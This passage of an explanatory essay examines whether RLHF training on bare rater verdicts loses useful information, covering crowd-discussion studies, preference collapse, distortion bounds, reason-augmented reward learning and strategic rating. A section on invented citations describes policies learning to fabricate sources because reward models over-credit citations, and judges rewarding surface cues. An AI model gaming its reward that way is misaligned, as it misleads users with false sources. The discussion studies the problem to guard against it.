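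However, those students saw only numbers, so they could learn that others disagreed but not whether the others knew something they didn't. In a 2016 study by Ryan Drapeau, Daniel Weld and colleagues, some crowd workers justified their labels on a difficult language task, and others reconsidered their own labels after reading a justification for the opposite answer. This improved individual accuracy by 20%. The researchers designed the method for questions that most workers initially get wrong.

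Discussion can also preserve some independence if it takes place in small, separate groups. In 2018 Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment with 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. Participants first worked alone to answer general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. A mistake that spread through one group did not affect the others, so averaging could still reduce it.

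These questions all had correct answers. Mike Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) compared an objective labelling task with a subjective one, deciding whether a text was sarcastic. Groups of crowd workers discussed the cases they had disagreed on. Whether they reached agreement depended on how much they had disagreed at first and why, and on how much and how well they discussed the case. A developer could use such discussions to test why raters disagree. If raters change their verdicts after someone points out a false claim or an overlooked instruction, more evidence or clearer guidelines would probably have prevented the disagreement.

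A group's agreement is harder to interpret when the question is about values. In a 2019 study, Navajas and colleagues had more than 3,000 people rate how acceptable various controversial actions were, then discuss them in groups of three. Groups often reached consensus when they included a confident person with a moderate view and people with extreme views who were less sure of them. The confident moderates had the most influence on the group's answer. A different mix of people might therefore have heard similar arguments and reached a different verdict, or none. A developer who recorded only the consensus would not know whether the others had changed their minds or merely given way. Asking each person again in private would help show which had happened.

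In 2017 Joseph Chee Chang, Saleema Amershi and Ece Kamar published Revolt, a system in which crowd workers label items and explain the labels they disagree on. Other workers use the explanations to sort the unclear items into groups, instead of settling on one label for each. If the task is to find pictures of cats, for example, cartoon cats might form one group. The developer then decides how to label each group, and can change that decision later without collecting new data. This costs more at the start than an ordinary vote, but it lets the developer see which kinds of items are unclear and choose the standard for them.

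## Whether losing the reasons matters for alignment

Reasons cost money to collect, and raters sometimes misreport their own. Collecting them is worthwhile only if models trained on bare verdicts turn out worse than they need to be. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Much of the disagreement between raters has structure.
2. The signals that developers usually collect can't separate this structure from noise.
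3. The right response depends on which it is. Developers should average out noise, adapt the model to stable tastes, and have the model ask the user when the task is unclear.
4. Training magnifies the error when a developer responds in the wrong way.

The first two premises are fairly well supported. Most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues studied had a plausible cause other than carelessness, and anonymous forced choices provably can't distinguish firm disagreement from wavering or indifference. But the second premise shows only that the usual verdicts carry too little information, and there are cheaper ways to add information than collecting written reasons.

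### Matching the response to the disagreement

Saravanan and colleagues turn the third premise into a rule. If many raters have no strict preference, the system should ask for more information or abstain. If few raters lack a strict preference but persistent disagreement is high, it should personalise. If both measures are low, the developer should treat the disagreement as noise. To apply the rule, the developer has to repeat questions and offer a "no preference" button, but raters don't have to explain their answers.

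The rule fails when raters firmly disagree because of evidence rather than taste, since asking them again can't show which is the cause. If the four raters who prefer the referral to a pharmacist know about a drug interaction, personalising would give the riskier direct answer to the users who have never heard of it. The developer should instead train the model to give everyone the referral, but could learn this only from a rater's reason or an expert's check.

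### How training magnifies a split

Written as a formula, the idealised solution from earlier gives response *y* to prompt *x* a probability proportional to

π₀(*y* | *x*) · e^(β · *r*(*x*, *y*))

where π₀ is the base model's probability, *r* is the reward, and β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the base model is weaker.

For a single pair of answers, the fitted reward gap is the logarithm of the odds in the vote. A six-to-four split gives a gap of ln 1.5, or 0.41, so training multiplies the odds of the more popular answer by 1.5 to the power β. If the base model gives the two answers equally often, the trained policy gives the more popular one this often:

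| β | Raters split 60–40 | Raters split 52–48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 5 | 88% | 60% |
| 10 | 98% | 69% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 98% |

At β = 10, the policy nearly always gives the answer that 60% of raters chose. This is good if every rater slightly prefers that answer. But if 40% of users firmly prefer the other answer, they almost never get it. And if nobody had a preference and the split came from ten random choices, the policy has dropped a good answer by accident.

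Halpern and colleagues describe the wider pattern as preference collapse, in which strong optimisation concentrates the policy on a few high-reward responses even when the reward would support a broader range. Some researchers therefore limit how hard the policy optimises. At β = 1, the policy in the table answers in the same proportions as the raters voted, even though no rater gave a reason. But about 10% of the time, it would also give an answer that 90% of raters reject. Developers want amplification when the reward is right, so the fourth premise makes a wrong reward matter more but doesn't show how often rewards are wrong.

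### How much benefit votes can hide

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how much average benefit a developer can lose by training on votes. In their model, each response gives each rater a benefit between 0 and 1. A rater who gets *u* from one response and *v* from another chooses the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−η(*u* − *v*))), where η sets how sharply choices depend on the difference in benefit. A method's distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit of the policy it produces, in the worst case over all populations.

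Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose η = 5 and there are many possible answers. About 20% of raters get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. The other 80% get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the rest. In a comparison with any other answer, the minority votes for the special answer about 99% of the time and the majority votes against it about 62% of the time, so the vote splits almost exactly 50–50. All other pairs split evenly too. The special answer gives an average benefit of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but a developer with one anonymous vote per rater can only guess which answer is special.

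Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee a distortion below (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)), which is close to η/2 when η is large. Nash learning, which trains a policy to hold its own against every rival policy in pairwise votes, achieves exactly this. The proof is short:

1. Let *L* = 1/4 and ℓ = (1/(1 + e^(−η)) − 1/2)/η. The shape of the choice curve ensures that a rater's chance of preferring the first response, minus 1/2, is at most η(*Lu* − ℓ*v*).
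2. Draw the first response from the Nash policy and the second from the policy with the highest average benefit. The Nash policy wins at least half of such votes, so the average of *Lu* − ℓ*v* can't be negative.
3. The best policy's average benefit is therefore at most *L*/ℓ times the Nash policy's, and *L*/ℓ equals the formula above.

For standard reward learning without a drift penalty, the corresponding proof uses the inequality twice, which squares the factor. The method's true worst case lies between order η and order η².

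| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 0.1 more | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for standard reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Sharper choices lead to larger losses because they reliably show which response a rater prefers but give less information about how much the rater prefers it.

Standard reward learning can do far worse when there is a limit on how far the policy can drift from the base model. Suppose nearly all comparisons in the data involve answer C, which the base model almost never gives. Most raters love C, get a little value from A and get none from B, while a tiny minority loves only B. The minority's votes can give B a slightly better record than A against C, so B gets a higher score than A. The policy can't reach C without drifting too far, so it learns to give B, which has no value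 for almost all raters.

In cases like this, the loss grows exponentially with η, while the guarantee for Nash learning still holds. With η = 10, a minority of 0.02% is enough to cut the average benefit by a factor of about 500. But this requires C to appear more than 20,000 times as often as A or B, which would not happen in any sensible dataset. Gölz and colleagues do not settle how badly standard reward learning can do when the comparisons come from the base model's own responses, which is closer to normal practice.

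These theorems are about strength of preference, and a rater's reason is only one clue to it. If the special answer is a warning that matters to people who take a certain tablet, a rater who writes "I take this tablet" has identified the minority. A rating on a finer scale might also identify it.

### Worst cases and a measured case

All these bounds describe worst-case populations. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured the loss on real tastes, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They generated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained policies on the comparisons, and used other people's ratings to calculate each policy's benefit. They did this for six overlapping groups, one containing everybody and the others defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise.

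Nash learning with one policy for everybody had an average distortion of 1.28 in the worst-served group, meaning that group's best fixed mix of coffees would have given it 28% more benefit. Choosing a coffee at random had a distortion of 1.12, so training on the whole population's votes left the worst-served group worse off than random choice would have. The researchers' own method, which can serve different groups differently, had a distortion of 1.08.

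In these runs, the simulated raters always chose the coffee they had rated higher. This corresponds to an infinite η, for which the theory gives no guarantee. At η = 4, the theoretical limit on the group-aware method's distortion is about 2.07, even with unlimited data. The measured distortion was 1.09, which is still a loss but well below that limit.

Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly because their tastes differed from the average, so other groupings might show smaller gains. Four coffees are also much simpler than open-ended answers. Still, the study is evidence against the strongest form of the four-premise argument. How the developer handled disagreement changed the outcome, and the developer could recover most of the loss by knowing who the raters were, without knowing why they liked a coffee.

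### When the citations are invented

Another argument for keeping the reasons applies even when raters agree. Suppose raters nearly always prefer answers with citations, some because they have checked the sources and others because they think citations look authoritative. Both groups give the same verdicts as long as every citation in the training data is genuine, but they disagree once a model invents one.

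Suppose the reward model adds *w*₁ points when an answer contains citations and *w*₂ points when real sources support its claims. The two always occur together in the training data, so the votes determine only the total. If that total is 2, the model fits the data equally well whether *w*₁ is 0, 1 or 2, and a million more votes on similar answers would not determine which is right. A standard penalty on large weights would set both to 1. An answer with an invented citation would then score 1 point more than the same answer without it, and at β = 5 training would multiply the odds of the first answer relative to the second by e⁵, or about 148.

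Policy training is likely to expose this problem because it reinforces whatever scores well, and inventing a source is easier than finding one. *R-Align* (2026) describes the same weakness in reward models that overvalue length and formatting.

Without the raters' reasons, a developer can still fix the problem by adding to the dataset answers that contain invented citations and hiring raters who check citations. But the developer first has to suspect that citations are the problem. A few comments like "I didn't open the links, but it looks well researched" would raise that suspicion.

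### Training on reasons

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ran a controlled version of this test with simulated robot arms. Each scene had a large cube and a small cube, one red and one blue, and the preferred behavior was always to handle the larger one. Within each task, the larger cube was always the same color during training, and the researchers then swapped the colors for testing.

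Every preference came with the reason "the cube is larger". The method turns this sentence into a direction in the reward model's internal space, then trains the model to explain the preference by differences along that direction. On the picking task with swapped colors, the reward models identified the preferred behavior this often:

| Training signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdicts on this task | 54% |
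| Verdicts on two tasks | 60% |
| Verdicts on two tasks, with reasons as an extra prediction target | 62% |
| Verdicts on two tasks, with reasons used as a direction | 82% |
| The same, with reasons for only a quarter of the pairs | 78% |

Collecting more verdicts barely helped the models trained without reasons, while the model with reasons reached 91% after the researchers doubled the data. Simply adding reasons to the training data achieved little, as the third row shows.

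Varied data provided some of the same protection. With four tasks, two where the larger cube was red and two where it was blue, the verdict-only model reached 71% on picking and the model with reasons reached 77%. On a pulling task, the verdict-only model did slightly better, at 91% against 86%. When the models worked from camera images, however, reasons raised accuracy on picking from 53% to 96%, even with four tasks.

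The main limitation is that software generated all the reasons, and every one was true. The reasons human raters give after making a choice would be less reliable.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, trained AI judges that list their reasons before choosing between two answers. One version earned a reward whenever its choice matched the human verdict. The other earned a reward only when its choice was right, and the reward was larger when its reasons matched those the human rater had written.

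On two benchmarks, adding reasons raised the average score from 76.8% to 82.9% for a smaller judge and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a larger one. The researchers then used the larger judges to train chat models. The model trained with the reason-based judge scored 69% on a creative writing test, while the model trained with the other judge scored 62%. On difficult general prompts, the gain was about two points, within the margin of error.

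Training on verdicts alone also made the judges' stated reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When human reasons were part of the reward, that share fell to almost zero. In one of the paper's examples, which closely resembles the citation problem, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini picked the better answer partly because its heading read "Under 100 Characters", while a stronger model, o3, based its choice on the actual lengths.

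When the researchers rewarded the judge only for matching human reasons, its choices began to contradict its own reasoning, so reasons alone were not a sufficient signal. The experiment also provides little evidence about disagreement, because the benchmarks have accepted right answers and the researchers built their own creative-writing test by discarding the 143 of 350 items on which annotators disagreed.

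*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) reports similar evidence from other tasks. Models trained with explanations did better on unfamiliar language tasks than models trained on labels alone, especially when the models were small.

An experiment on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog comes closest to isolating the effect of reasons. Researchers gave two models documents with different reasons for preferring certain cheeses, one set appealing to affordability and the other to American values. They then trained both models on the same cheese preferences, and each model generalized toward the value in its documents. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that this kind of training also improved adherence to a developer's intended values in new situations. In separate work on Claude, Anthropic found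 that demonstrations of good behavior were often insufficient, and that teaching the model to explain why some actions are better was among the most effective methods.

These last experiments show that identical preferences can lead to different behavior depending on the reasons that accompany them. The developer supplied those reasons, though, and raters' comments might not work as well. Taken together, the experiments support the generalisation argument better than they support the argument from disagreement.

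### Where verdicts are enough

A rater's reason adds little when a program can check the answer, because the check stays the same however the model behaves later. Programs can check much of the mathematics and coding that now dominates training.

Tasks on which raters agree are a weaker exception. Raters agreed or differed only slightly on most of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues studied, and a developer loses little by pooling those judgments for familiar kinds of answer. But the raters in the citation example also agree, so agreement answers the first argument but not the second.

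Personalisation works well for taste, as the coffee study suggests. But it requires groups to differ in ways the developer can observe, and a model that adapts to each user can reinforce that user's mistakes. Halpern and colleagues note that some people have called for limits on personalisation because it could narrow what people read and entrench their existing views.

Developers can also settle conflicts in a written specification. If it requires a chatbot to mention known drug interactions, nobody needs to ask the six raters why they chose the direct answer. But specifications leave gaps. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a tired user who asks for health advice. A chatbot should be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid causing anxiety, and the best response depends on which principle comes first. In two safety datasets, they found that annotators often chose between principles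 arbitrarily. Reward models could learn to weigh the principles much as annotators did, but RLHF did not reliably pass this weighting on to the chatbot.

The cost of collecting reasons is a serious objection, but a weaker one than it looks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs high-quality human annotation, which limits its scale. But the dataset they used already contained written reasons, and they argue that asking for reasons is a common way to make raters more careful. Hwang and colleagues' result with a quarter of the reasons suggests that a developer may need explanations for only a sample of the comparisons.

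### Raters who vote strategically

So far we have assumed that raters report their real preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if a voting rule always picks a single winner from three or more options, and each option can win, then either one voter dictates the result or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

Raters can manipulate standard reward learning because it approximates the Borda count, in which they can help their favorite option by ranking a strong rival below an option they like even less. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists this weakness among its objections to training on combined preferences, and An and Du include strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

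Paid raters usually have little to gain from such tactics, because they rarely care which answer wins and may lose work if their verdicts look odd. The risk is greater when a developer invites the public to shape a model's political answers, or when companies compete for places on a leaderboard.

Asking raters for reasons only partly prevents manipulation. A rater who invents a factual objection may be caught if someone checks it, but nobody can check a claim about taste. Reasons can also create a new way to manipulate the results. In OpenAI's CoVal dataset, for example, participants rate criteria from −10 to 10. If a developer averages such ratings, a participant who cares only mildly about a criterion can gain influence by answering 10.

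An and Du describe a way to measure how much bidders can gain by lying in auctions trained with machine learning. A program searches for each bidder's most profitable lie, and the designer trains the auction to keep that profit low. An and Du warn that a weak search can miss the best lies and make an auction look safer than it is. A developer who tested a preference-pooling method this way would face the same difficulty.

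### Whether legitimacy requires reasons

Some critics hold that discarding reasons would be wrong even if it made models no worse. Courts have to explain their rulings, which lets others criticise or appeal them. Buyl and colleagues note that legal scholars see this transparency as a source of courts' legitimacy. They warn that alignment could become a "kangaroo court" if arbitrary judgments shape a model and nobody has to account for them.

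The comparison supports requiring reasons from whoever makes the final decision, but less clearly from everyone who contributes a verdict. Voters in a secret ballot don't explain themselves, and most people still accept the result because they had a vote and knew the rules. But a company selects its raters, they usually don't know how it will combine their judgments, and most of the people who will use the model had no say. Written comments from raters would not fix any of this. A developer could do more for legitimacy by publishing who the raters were, how it pooled their verdicts, and why it overruled any of them.

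Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and reject pooling preferences as the goal. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are the wrong starting point. They argue that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. Unlike voting, negotiating a standard requires people to tell each other what they want from it and why.

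The proposal would be hard to carry out because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has too many stakeholders to meet together, and some of them will never agree. But one part of it is easy to adopt. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that current methods confuse judgments about a particular norm with overall preferences. A developer could ask raters which answer better protects the user's health, and separately which is clearer, instead of asking only which is better. Each judgment would then record part of the rater's reason without requiring a written explanation.
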